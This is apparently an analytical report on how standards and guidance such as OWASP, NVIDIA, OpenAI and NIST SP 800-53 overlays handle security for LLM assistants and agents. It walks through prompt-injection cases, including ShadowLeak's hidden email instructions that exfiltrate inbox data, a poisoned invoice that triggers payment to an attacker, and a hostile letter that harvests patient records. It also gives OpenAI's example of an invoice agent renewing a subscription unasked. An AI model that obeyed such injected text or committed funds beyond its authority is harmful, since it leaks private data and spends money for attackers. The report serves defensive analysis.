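Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that assessors scored each product's documented default configuration using public evidence, such as manuals, code and published research. An agent had the trifecta if it took in content from anyone other than its operator, could read private or privileged data, and had any default channel for sending data outside. These criteria are so broad that an agent a company buys to read and act on its email would almost certainly meet them.

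The 98% figure does not mean that 98% of companies' deployments are open to theft. The assessors chose products to cover ten types of agent and include the leading suppliers, so the sample was not random. More importantly, they assessed products, not customers' installations, and a customer can disconnect the mailbox or add more services. Neelou and colleagues themselves recommend scoring every agent twice, once as shipped and once as the customer has configured it.

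The report is also inconsistent in places. One passage describes the third property as the ability to execute tools, which is not the same as the ability to send data out. Another says that some types of agent, including simple conversational bots, score as less risky because they lack one of the three properties, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% figure.

Still, the finding is probably roughly right, and it matters for conditional rules. If nearly every agent product has all three capabilities by default, a rule that applies only to such products covers nearly all of them, so it is almost a fixed control. Suppliers could then ship their agents with one capability switched off and leave customers to justify switching it on. Neelou and colleagues found that suppliers usually do the opposite. They tend to leave protective controls off, make them optional or charge extra for them.

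Some of their other numbers deserve more caution. They report that whether an agent can execute tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but their blast radius score is partly a score for running code, so a strong relationship was almost inevitable. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a standard could rely mainly on that one question. They also classify only 11% of the agents as both capable and well defended. Since the method gives little credit for defences that suppliers do not document publicly, some of the other 89% may be better protected than they appear.

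Neelou and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a supplier's security certificates and its agent's defences, except for monitoring. They explain that the certificates cover how a company manages staff and incidents, not whether its agent can open an attacker's web page. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* describes all the results as applying to one point in time. Adversa sells AI security, so it benefits when buyers worry about agents.

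### How often attackers use these flaws

Known attacks are much rarer than vulnerable products. Anthropic said in March 2026 that the threats it had listed came from research, not from incidents it had observed. In June, Neelou and colleagues wrote that most demonstrations of injected instructions leading to harmful actions still came from laboratories and hired testers. The confirmed attacks were concentrated in the software supply chain, meaning the packages, connectors and platforms developers use to build agents.

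Cline's case belongs to both groups, since a prompt injection flaw exposed the token that the intruder used to tamper with a package. The incident happened a month before Anthropic's statement and involved a bot running on Claude. It doesn't contradict the statement, because Anthropic was describing where its list came from, not claiming that nobody had ever attacked an agent. Khan says he was not the intruder, and the AI Incident Database reproduces his statement that he tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's project.

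In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and investment, but it doesn't show how many victims there have been, if any. It also makes Anthropic's March statement a poor guide to the risk in December.

Attackers may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and send private data to an attacker's web address, and the researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The service's own servers sent the data, so the victim's employer might have seen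 nothing unusual on its network. With Rovo, a user who reopened the chat would have seen a normal answer and no trace of the theft.

A supplier's statement that it knows of no attacks is stronger evidence if the supplier could have detected them. Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own logs, so its report that EchoLeak harmed no customers is fairly reassuring. Supabase's statement that no customer had reported a leak through the connector is weaker evidence, because the connector ran on other people's machines and the victims might not have known.

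### Failures that nobody publishes

These cases cannot establish a failure rate, because nobody counts the deployments that work safely. Fifty known leaks, for example, could have come from a hundred products or a million.

Disclosures also depend on which products researchers choose to study. At least four named disclosures between June 2025 and December 2026 concerned Microsoft's Copilot products. These products may be unusually insecure, or researchers may study them more because so many companies use them. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat a product with no reported flaws as unexamined, not as safe.

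Most of the groups that found these flaws are security companies, which gain publicity from dramatic findings. Microsoft's patches confirm that the Copilot flaws were real. The evidence for the Rovo leak is PromptArmor's own demonstration. PromptArmor says Atlassian thanked it for its 23 May report and opened a case, but sent nothing further despite several reminders. Atlassian did act on at least one other report, fixing a flaw that let a single crafted link extract company data, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026).

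Official records add little to the discoverers' accounts. The entry for EchoLeak describes the flaw in one sentence and does not mention images or approved addresses, so another developer could not tell from it what to change.

The largest gap in the published cases is probably internal tools. If a clinic builds its own inbox assistant, outside researchers cannot buy a copy to test, and the clinic has little reason to publish a flaw it finds and fixes. The published cases also omit leaks that involve no attacker. When the receptionist learns through the assistant what is in the psychiatrist's notes, the software has done what its permissions allowed, so the leak does not obviously belong in a catalogue of software flaws. The published cases are therefore much better evidence for precautions against outsiders than for any rule about which employees should see which records.

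## What published guidance fixes and what it leaves to the developer

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* called for "appropriate segregation" of environments that hold sensitive code or data. Two years later, Cline put its bug-report bot online with inadequate segregation because it had overlooked a shared store. Cline could still have claimed to be following the official advice, since the bot ran on a temporary machine and could not change the company's code.

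A phrase like "appropriate segregation" lets the same document apply to a hospital and a games company, but each has to decide what is appropriate. Other recommendations are specific enough for both to follow without making that judgement.

### Five sources of advice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their guidelines in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover every kind of machine learning system, from design to maintenance, and mention prompt injection only briefly. NCSC and CISA acknowledge that some of the advice will not apply directly to every organisation, and tell readers to consider it alongside their own uses and likely attackers.

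NVIDIA's guidelines are much narrower and deal with connecting a model to outside resources. OWASP keeps two lists of the ten biggest risks, one for LLM applications and one for agents. It released the agent list in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The entry on the LLM list closest to the clinic's problems is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers systems that can do more than their job requires.

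David C's December 2025 post sets out four steps: teach developers about prompt injection, design the system to limit the damage, make attacks harder, and monitor for them. OpenAI's August 2026 guide is for security chiefs whose companies are introducing agents.

All five sources recommend restricting access, putting limits outside the model instead of trusting its output, and keeping logs. They differ on human approval. OWASP and OpenAI want it for the most serious actions. NCSC and CISA suggest it for one case, when a user is about to send potentially sensitive information to an outside service. NVIDIA suggests something similar for bookings, where the model could give the user a link to a pre-filled form instead of making the appointment itself. David C doesn't mention approval in his four steps and relies on safeguards that involve no LLM.

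The sources draw on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. OWASP's entry on excessive agency lists NVIDIA's guidelines as a reference. David C cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection, and OpenAI cites OWASP's lists and contributed to the NCSC and CISA guidelines. The leaks from real products support the shared advice better, since tighter limits on access would have stopped both the Supabase and the Cline attacks.

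The table sorts the main recommendations into the four senses of "standardise".

| Sense | Recommendation | Who recommends it | What the deployer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Use shared names for risks, such as "excessive agency" | OWASP | Nothing |
| Common procedure | Work out what an attacker could make the system do | NCSC and CISA, David C, OpenAI | The data, tools and sources of text in this deployment |
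| Common procedure | Give the system the least access its task needs | All five | What the task needs |
| Common procedure | Ask whether AI suits the task at all | NCSC and CISA, David C | How much risk is tolerable |
| Conditional rule | If a tool acts for a user, run it with that user's permissions | NVIDIA, OWASP | Who may see and do what |
| Conditional rule | If the model reads an outsider's text, reduce its privileges to the outsider's | David C | Who wrote each text |
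| Conditional rule | If an action is "high-impact" or "consequential", require approval | OWASP, OpenAI | Which actions count |
| Fixed control | Keep passwords and keys where the model cannot read them | NVIDIA, OpenAI | Almost nothing |
| Fixed control | Log what the system does | All five | What to mask and who may read the log |

Every source recommends least privilege for every system, but how much access that allows depends on what the system does. The least access a payroll assistant needs would be far too much for a shop's chatbot. Developers therefore have to decide whether their system needs each tool and permission.

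The controls that published guidance fixes mostly concern the software around the model. The clearest example is hiding credentials from the model, since a tool can log in to a database on the model's behalf without showing it the password. Logging applies almost as widely but protects less. OWASP classes it among the measures that limit damage but don't prevent it. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

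Even a precise rule can do harm where its assumptions don't hold. NVIDIA advises that when a user lacks permission to use a resource, the software should rebuild the model's answer as though the attempt had never happened. This stops strangers from mapping a company's internal systems. But suppose a doctor covering for a colleague asks the clinic's AI assistant whether a patient has any allergies, but lacks permission to open that part of the record. If the assistant answers without mentioning the refusal, she may conclude that the patient has none. OpenAI wants the people who operate an agent to know which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. A public website should probably follow NVIDIA's advice, but a clinic's assistant should at least tell the user that it could not open the record.

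### Filling in "high-impact" and "sensitive"

Some guidance is fairly specific about which actions are most serious. OpenAI counts changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and "material" external or financial actions as consequential. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest LLM list by the security company Citadelo, lists sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions as actions that need human confirmation.

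A developer could apply Citadelo's list without knowing anything about the business. For the clinic's inbox assistant, though, "sending" covers every reply, even one that only gives the opening hours, so the receptionist would again have to check 200 drafts a day. The clinic could exempt replies that contain no patient information, but it would then have to decide what counts as patient information and find a way to check for it.

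Citadelo's list also omits reading. When the assistant told the receptionist what was in the psychiatrist's notes, it did not send, delete, pay for, deploy or change anything, so nobody would have had to approve the disclosure. OpenAI's definition might cover it as a movement of sensitive data, if the clinic had classed the notes as sensitive and recognised that showing them to a receptionist counts as moving them.

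Sensitive data is becoming harder to define by category. According to Citadelo, how severe a disclosure is under the 2026 list depends on what the recipient can learn from it. This change is sensible because it would cover a salary that an agent works out from a budget and an offer letter. But it requires more local knowledge than a list of data types does, because what people can learn from a document depends on what they already know.

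The agent list leaves similar gaps. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Descope, which sells identity software, quotes the list as recommending human approval for "goal-changing actions" to stop attackers from redirecting an agent. Developers would have to decide whether an agent has changed its goal or only found another way to pursue it.

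Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that the approver checks the request. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's bank account. The finance manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment, so the company loses the money even though it followed the rule.

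Auth0 proposes a separate approval request, which its own product provides. This could help if the request shows the manager the actual bank details, away from the assistant's explanation. OpenAI similarly recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. However, a manager in a hurry can still approve a request that includes these details.

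### NVIDIA's browser rule

NVIDIA's "Golden Rule" is one of the most useful rules in these sources, though it has limits. NVIDIA tells developers to treat the model as a web browser "under the complete control of the user", and to treat everything it produces as untrusted. Any service that the model calls must run with that user's permissions. Developers should also rethink the integration if they would not deliberately expose the same interface directly to the internet.

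The rule works well when the user is the attacker. Suppose a shop's customer persuades a chatbot to request another customer's order details. The gateway in front of the order database checks who is logged in and refuses the request. The shop doesn't need to predict what the customer will type, just as an ordinary website doesn't need to predict which web addresses a visitor will try.

The rule fails when a third party steers the model. Suppose a doctor, who may open all the clinic's records and send email, asks the assistant to summarise a letter from outside the clinic. The letter contains hidden instructions for the assistant to collect other patients' records and email them to an attacker. The gateway checks whether the doctor may open those records and send email. She may do both, so the checks pass, although she asked only for a summary.

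Developers do not fully control an LLM, just as they do not fully control a user's browser. Web developers have long had to defend against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The other site may accept the request because it carries the visitor's credentials. Developers defend against this by checking that the request came from their own pages. An LLM has no equally reliable way to mark which of its requests came from the user and which came from a letter it was given to read.

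As a partial remedy, NVIDIA asks developers to check, as far as possible, that values returned by outside services have the expected contents and format. This is practical for a price or a date, since software can reject anything that isn't one, but it helps little with a letter, which can contain almost any text and still be normal.

OWASP repeats the rule about user permissions but adds protection against this kind of attack. In its example, an assistant that summarises a user's mailbox receives an email whose hidden instructions make it search for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP says the developer can prevent this by using a mail tool that cannot send, requesting read-only permission from the mail service, or making the user press "send" on every draft. The first two would not hinder this assistant, since it never needs to send email. The clinic's inbox assistant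 is meant to send replies, so only the third would suit it.

David C's rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text closes the gap more generally. Combined with NVIDIA's rule, it lets the assistant do only what the user and the author of every text in the prompt may all do:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ first author's permissions ∩ second author's permissions ∩ …

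The symbol ∩ means the permissions the lists share. When the prompt includes the hostile letter, the doctor's broad permissions shrink to those of a stranger, and the attack fails.

Taken literally, though, the combined rule would disable much of the records assistant. Patient files contain many letters from hospital staff who have no right to browse the clinic's records. After reading one, the assistant could no longer open the rest of the file to compare the letter with last year's test results. The clinic would probably decide to trust letters that arrive through a secure link from a known hospital. That may well be reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about local sources that a general guide cannot provide.

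### The invoice agent

In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription so that it can carry on working. The example involves no attacker or sensitive record. OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would each handle the job. The employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because the renewal doesn't match its rules. The agent may infer that renewing helps with its task and try to pay.

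Suppose the company uses a list of permissions to prevent this. The agent may pay approved vendors up to £500 each, and the signing company is an approved vendor. Last month, the agent correctly paid it £40 for an invoice, and the renewal also costs £40, so no rule about vendors and amounts can allow one payment and block the other.

The company could add a rule against entering into contracts. But the payment system would then need to identify which payments create a contract, and this depends on the terms agreed with each supplier. A subscription may renew only if the company pays, or it may renew automatically unless somebody cancels it. If it has renewed automatically, the company already owes the money, and refusing to pay might put it in breach.

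OWASP's advice on "goal-changing actions" doesn't clearly settle the matter either. The agent was still trying to get invoices processed, so its goal had arguably not changed.

A stricter rule would let the agent pay only invoices that match an approved purchase order. Any company could adopt it, and it would block the renewal unless someone had already approved the purchase. It works because a person with authority has made the decision beforehand and left a record that software can check. A company that doesn't raise purchase orders for small subscriptions would have to start. The agent would also become more like conventional software that stops at anything unexpected, so there would be less reason to use one.

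OpenAI prefers to let routine invoices through and send new commitments to a person. Each company still has to define a new commitment and decide who may make one. One firm might let an office manager renew any subscription under £500, while another requires the legal department to sign everything. Neither policy is wrong, but a renewal the office manager could authorise at the first firm would be unauthorised at the second without legal's signature.

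A general standard could still include useful requirements. OpenAI's checklist tells security chiefs to keep an inventory of agents that records each one's accountable owner, its business purpose, and what it can access and do. They should also require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. An assessor could check that every agent had an owner and a written purpose, even though the standard could not specify either.

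### When the advice is to do without an LLM

David C advises organisations not to use an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. NCSC and CISA want developers to consider whether to use AI at the start of a project, when changing course is easier. They say developers should be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do the task before considering how to secure it. OpenAI's guide focuses on deciding when an agent is ready for production.

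The decision can apply to just part of a product. Patients could check their next appointment by logging in to a website that looks up the date with a parameterised query, so the inbox assistant would not need access to records. Patients would lose the convenience of asking by email, and some who struggle with websites would telephone instead, but a stranger could no longer extract anyone's appointment by emailing the assistant.

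Neither source gives a threshold for how much risk is too much. Setting one would be difficult because organisations differ in what they could gain and what they could lose. An understaffed hospital might reasonably accept a risk that a well-staffed clinic would reject. The patients whose records are at stake might disagree with both, and none of the five sources explains how to take their view into account.

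A standard could require developers to record the decision to use an LLM, including the alternatives they considered and who accepted the remaining risk. Teams would then at least have to consider whether ordinary software would do before adopting an LLM.

### Vague advice and dated detail

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that developers often lack clear, practical guidance on defences. It proposes a public collection of trustworthy resources, with a short "Start here" section for software developers who aren't security experts.

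*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that developers get more secure code from a model when they state exact requirements, such as hashing passwords with a salt (storing a scrambled version mixed with random data). Most developers lack the security experience to write such requirements, so telling them to "make it secure" doesn't give them the detail they need. In one case, the model produced code that it described in a comment as "HIGHLY insecure in a real application".

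Some detailed advice still applies after the technology changes, despite the common objection that it goes out of date. NVIDIA's guidelines describe software that decides what to do next by scanning a model's output for a word such as "FINISH", and note that the area was too new for any "standard practice". Developers now commonly connect tools through MCP, but NVIDIA's advice to check permissions at a gateway applies to both methods because it doesn't depend on how the model calls a tool.

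Citadelo reports that OWASP's LLM list grew from 46 pages in the 2025 edition to 122 in 2026. Several rankings also changed. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, while improper output handling, which concerns software that uses a model's output without enough checking, fell from fifth to tenth. A team that had set its priorities by the 2025 ranking would have to reconsider them after a year or so. Yet Citadelo found that the recommended measures against excessive agency had barely changed.

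The rankings are also less well supported than the measures. OWASP based most of the weighting on a community vote and a quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which it could classify 6,639. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection came first even though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. The incident count could also be low because attackers rarely use the method. Developers can follow the advice either way, because limiting what a model can do also reduces the damage from its ordinary mistakes.

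More detailed guidance does not necessarily have better coverage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored security frameworks on how well they address 193 items relevant to systems of several agents. OWASP's agent list came first, but it covered only 65.3% of the items and earned the top score of 3 on 28 of them. A US defence toolkit came second, with 62.2% coverage. It tells developers to use particular products, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which makes the advice easy to follow, but somebody has to revise it whenever a better product appears or an old one stops working. The scores measure what each document covers, not whether systems built with its help are safer.

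Longer guides can supply missing technical detail but not missing local detail, though both sides of this argument tend to treat the two as one problem. A central body could have warned GitHub users about the shared store that Cline overlooked, and could update the warning when GitHub changes. But it could not have told OpenAI's hypothetical company which of its payments create a new commitment.

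The technical detail can go in a separate document that changes more often than the principle. For example, Google's Android Developers guide, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, applies the general advice on excessive agency to the permissions an Android app can request. App developers get instructions in familiar terms, and Google can revise them without waiting for OWASP. NIST's control overlays similarly adapt a general list of controls to one kind of system.

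### Whether developers follow the advice

OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours, but it is harder to establish how many of those downloads led to a change in a product.

*AI Security Priorities* cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating AI security. That 37% could include processes that existed only on paper. The survey suggests that most organisations were not yet carrying out even the common procedures in the table.

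Suppliers have been slow to adopt some of the oldest advice. In 2023, NCSC and CISA told them to make the most secure settings the default and to provide good audit logs at no extra charge. Three years later, Neelou and colleagues found that agent suppliers still tended to leave protections off or charge extra for them. Suppliers probably ignore the advice because secure defaults make a product less convenient to try. Vagueness can't be the main reason, since following the 2023 advice requires no local knowledge.

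Among individual developers, experience seems to make a large difference. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied people who use AI coding assistants and found that, without formal guidance, they devised their own precautions. Some restricted the assistant's permissions or wrote configuration files to constrain it. Others reviewed changes one at a time, or asked the assistant about remaining security problems once the program worked. The study judged these precautions effective when used, but most of the less experienced participants had none.

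Restricting permissions is also the advice that all five sources share, so some developers evidently find it practical enough to work out for themselves. Written guidance would probably help the other developers most, if it reached them. However, these developers were using an AI tool to write software, not building one that handles other people's records, where they may find mistakes harder to notice.

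Experienced teams have difficulties too. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) studied 20 people who build agents for software engineering, 15 of them from large technology companies. The six challenges it identified include safety trade-offs, instability when the underlying model changes, and tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle to filling the gaps in general guidance. For example, a company can't give an agent its rules about who may renew a contract if only the finance manager knows them and has never written them down.

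Researchers may also be studying the wrong safeguards. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews dozens of academic papers and deployed systems. The review found that companies rely on setting policies in advance, asking for approval as the agent runs and limiting its permissions, but academic papers barely study them. It also found that these methods leave users caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. Human approval therefore has less research behind it than its place in the guidance might suggest.

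### Whether the advice helps

The best controlled evidence comes from a related problem, the security of code written by AI. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 AI-written web applications, in which adding an explicit security instruction based on OWASP's advice reduced the number of reported security problems by about a third. The reduction was similar for both coding tools tested, so in this case a general instruction carried over between tools.

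With the general security instruction, about two thirds of the reported problems remained. The instruction also led the coding tool to choose software libraries for the added security features, and each library can bring flaws that a reviewer would not see in the generated code. The researchers therefore recommend fitting the security request to the application's requirements, naming the libraries to use and auditing whatever the tool installs. A developer can copy the general instruction in seconds, but needs some knowledge of the application to follow these recommendations.

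The experiment measured flaws in ordinary web applications, so its result may not apply to leaks from LLM integrations. An instruction to a coding tool also differs from a guide that people have to read, interpret and find time to apply. None of these studies compares integrations whose developers followed the guidance with similar ones whose developers did not. In a fair test, researchers would give two groups of developers the same brief, such as building the clinic's inbox assistant, give only one group a guide, and then attack everything both groups built.

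## How formal standards and data law adapt common requirements to each use

A phrase like "appropriate segregation" leaves a detail unspecified, which a busy developer can easily miss. Formal security standards also have to leave details open, since a tax office and a weather service can't use identical safeguards. The people who write these standards usually keep one catalogue of controls, mark the details left open, and make each organisation record what it decided for each.

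The best-known catalogue of controls is NIST's SP 800-53. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of these controls, and anyone else may use the catalogue. A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, explains how to select controls from it. NIST accepts that no single set suits every situation, and calls its ready-made lists a starting point.

### Choosing a baseline and tailoring it

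An organisation first rates how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality (the wrong person reads something), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (it stops working). Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest determines the level for the whole system:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The level then determines the baseline, a predefined list of controls. NIST uses the highest rating because one kind of failure usually leads to the others.

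Suppose the clinic's inbox assistant rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity, and low for availability because staff could answer the emails themselves. Its overall rating is then moderate. The manuals assistant rates low for confidentiality but moderate for integrity, because a wrong answer could hurt someone, so its overall rating is also moderate.

The two assistants therefore start from the same list, even though a stranger could steal records through only one of them. The rating measures how bad a failure would be and doesn't account for who can supply text to the model. Any correction has to be made in the next stage, which NIST calls tailoring.

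Tailoring begins with removing controls that don't apply. An organisation without wireless networks can drop the controls for them. Because the manuals assistant has a low confidentiality rating, the clinic may also relax some controls that protect only confidentiality, if a risk assessment supports this. It may not remove controls arbitrarily or drop any that the law requires. It must account for every control in the baseline, and a responsible official must approve the reason for each removal.

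An organisation that needs a protection but cannot implement the control that provides it can substitute a compensating control. In NIST's example, a small organisation with too few staff to divide sensitive duties between people instead audits more often, trains staff for their roles or screens them more carefully.

Organisations then fill in the parameters, which are marked blanks for details such as how often to run a scan. Those that regularly exchange information can agree to use the same values.

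Finally, the organisation adds controls that the baseline lacks. NIST's baselines do not account for insiders who abuse their access, skilled attackers who persist for months, or information that needs special protection by law. Health records often have such protection, so the clinic should expect to add controls. An obvious candidate for the inbox assistant is SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, which addresses the clinic's worst risk most directly but isn't in the moderate baseline.

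A system can inherit controls run by someone else, such as a login service. NIST expects each system's owner to determine whether an inherited control protects that system. Microsoft's customers could not easily have done this for the Copilot sandbox, whose documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

All of this takes skill, and the baselines rest on the assumption that an organisation has the staff and resources to implement them. NIST warns that small businesses may not have them, and a medical practice with four doctors and a part-time IT contractor probably lacks them.

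### Least privilege at the clinic

The catalogue's control AC-6 requires least privilege. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it allows users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for tasks the organisation has assigned them. The phrase about processes suits an LLM assistant well.

AC-6, the least-privilege control, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so a clinic that rated its assistant as low-impact would have to add the control separately. All five sources of guidance in the previous section, by contrast, recommended least privilege for every system.

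Several enhancements make the control more specific. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AC-6(2)* sets out AC-6(2), which requires people whose accounts can reach security functions to use an ordinary account for everything else. Each organisation specifies which security functions the rule covers. AC-6(7) requires periodic reviews of who has which privileges.

| Control | What the catalogue fixes | What the clinic decides for its records assistant |
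|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Access must be necessary for an assigned task | What each job involves and which records it needs |
| AC-6(2) | Staff with security powers use an ordinary account for ordinary work | Which powers count, such as changing the assistant's permissions |
| AC-6(7) | Somebody reviews privileges and removes those no longer needed | How often, and for which roles |

AC-6(2) is an old control, but it is still useful for LLM tools. If the records assistant runs with its user's permissions, a prompt injection during an administrator's session runs with administrator access. The damage would be more limited if the administrator were using an ordinary account.

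The catalogue leaves each clinic to decide whether a receptionist may see a psychiatrist's notes. Once the clinic has written down that receptionists need only appointment times, an auditor can compare that rule with what the LLM assistant's account can open. An account that can read every file fails, and the auditor doesn't have to judge what medical confidentiality requires. A clinic with a bad rule can still pass, because the auditor checks only whether access matches the rule.

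Auditors have traditionally passed or failed each control separately. NIST suggests also grouping controls that serve one purpose into "capabilities". For the inbox assistant, the purpose might be to stop strangers from obtaining patient records, which the clinic could test by sending hostile emails. Such a test could have caught the leak in Peters-Gill and colleagues' three-agent system, which happened even though every agent kept to its own plan.

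### What an overlay adds

An overlay saves organisations most of the work of tailoring the catalogue, because one group does it for a type of system and publishes the result. Without one, a thousand clinics could each tailor the catalogue and end up with similar lists. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the group can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set parameters. NIST already has overlays for email systems, supply-chain risk and sensitive but unclassified government information.

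NIST proposed overlays for AI in August 2025. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the notice that launched the project, promised "implementation-focused guidelines" and invited the public to help write them. The project, then called COSAiS, has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an LLM assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which scores or forecasts things
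- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The overlays are voluntary, and NIST planned to draft them one at a time, starting in late 2025. In January 2026, it published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). It now aimed to issue a full draft of that overlay between April and June and, if it had the resources, to finish the series in 2027. The overlay for generative AI will follow the one for predictive AI, and the overlay for agents will come last.

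The project became COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, records the change. On 2 December the page listed no draft for LLM assistants or agents, so developers of the systems with the greatest reach have the longest wait for one. The latest technical document on the page was still the January outline.

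### What the January outline contains

The outline is the best available sign of how specific the later volumes will be. It covers 11 sample controls, five from the moderate baseline and six additions, including SC-7(10). It shows that NIST would expand the explanation for all 11, set a parameter for only one, on vulnerability scanning, and change none of the requirements.

The original control leaves the frequency of scans blank. In the outline, NIST specifies scans on two occasions that depend on the technology, when the system goes into use and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline. Each organisation still chooses the interval for other scans.

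The least-privilege entry similarly extends AC-6 to models, pipelines and AI agents, and suggests giving each automated service its own identity and access to specific datasets only. This is useful to a developer who thought least privilege applied only to people, but the developer still has to specify the datasets.

The outline recommends detecting unauthorised commands by checking incoming data for system commands, much as developers check for SQL injection. It would be risky for NIST to copy this suggestion into the LLM volume. David C warns against the comparison with SQL injection, and a scanner might find no command in an email that politely asks an assistant to forward a file.

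The overlays also assume that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. This is reasonable for a federal agency, but the four-doctor practice would have to implement the baseline, which is the hard part, before an overlay could help. NIST has asked for other ways to decide which controls to assume an organisation has.

### Whether five use cases are enough

The five use cases mostly separate systems by technology and by how many agents they contain. The manuals assistant and the records assistant would both count as LLM assistants. The inbox assistant, if it sends its own replies, is a single agent. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the concept paper's example of an agent is a company copilot that creates calendar entries. Such a copilot might have access to one person's calendar, while the clinic's agent has access to every patient's medical history and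 receives messages from strangers.

Some of the categories are useful. It makes sense to have a separate one for systems with several agents, because Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness in connected agents. But the categories leave out most of the deployment context.

NIST seems to have noticed this with predictive AI. The concept paper had four versions of that use case, and the outline has two. One uses the company's own data to predict when machinery will need maintenance. The other screens job applicants' CVs, which come from the public. This is nearly the distinction between trusted and untrusted content, within a single overlay.

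The LLM volume could go further in the same direction by basing requirements on the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An overlay could require SC-7(10) for tools with all three properties and set lighter requirements for the rest. The inbox assistant would then get stricter controls than the manuals assistant, even though both have a moderate impact level.

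Eight combinations would still be too few to capture every difference that matters. A dental practice and a psychiatric clinic could give the same three answers but need different rules about what receptionists may read. The outline calls for organisations to refine the controls for their own systems, which is probably as much as a national body can ask.

Requirements can instead be divided by industry. The US regulator of national banks has written a framework for its examiners for AI used in lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). It covers each system's purpose and permitted use, and includes illustrative risk tiers. Focusing on banks narrows the range of data and laws involved, but a bank's systems differ so much that the regulator still needed tiers.

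Agreement on terms is moving faster than agreement on requirements. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, so a developer who recognises a risk can find what other standards recommend. In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its catalogue of attacks, which now centres on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Neither document is binding on developers, but an overlay would be hard to write without names for the attacks it is meant to stop.

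### Giving agents an identity

Under AC-6, access should be limited, but a computer system can limit an agent's access only if it can tell which agent is calling and for whom. A separate NIST project on this began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

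NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* describes the habits that worried the agency's security engineers. People give agents their own passwords, so the logs can't show whether a person or an agent did something. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who gets hold of them, and leave these keys in configuration files and logs. Agents often get far broader access than they need. When agents keep asking for permission, people learn to click "allow" without reading.

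NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user it works for. Much of the technology this requires already exists. For example, OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol, lets one program use another on someone's behalf without having their password.

In the clinic, a receptionist could log in and open the records assistant. The login service then issues the assistant a token, a digital pass that names both the assistant and the receptionist. The token lasts ten minutes and permits only reading appointment times. If the assistant requests the psychiatrist's notes, the records system refuses, however persuasive the prompt. A further protocol, DPoP, makes the assistant prove that it holds a secret key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

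Short lifetimes would have helped Cline, since a ten-minute token would have expired long before the intruder used it.

These protocols carry over well between organisations because the pass has the same format everywhere and each organisation decides what it contains. A hospital and a shoe shop can use the same login software but grant quite different permissions.

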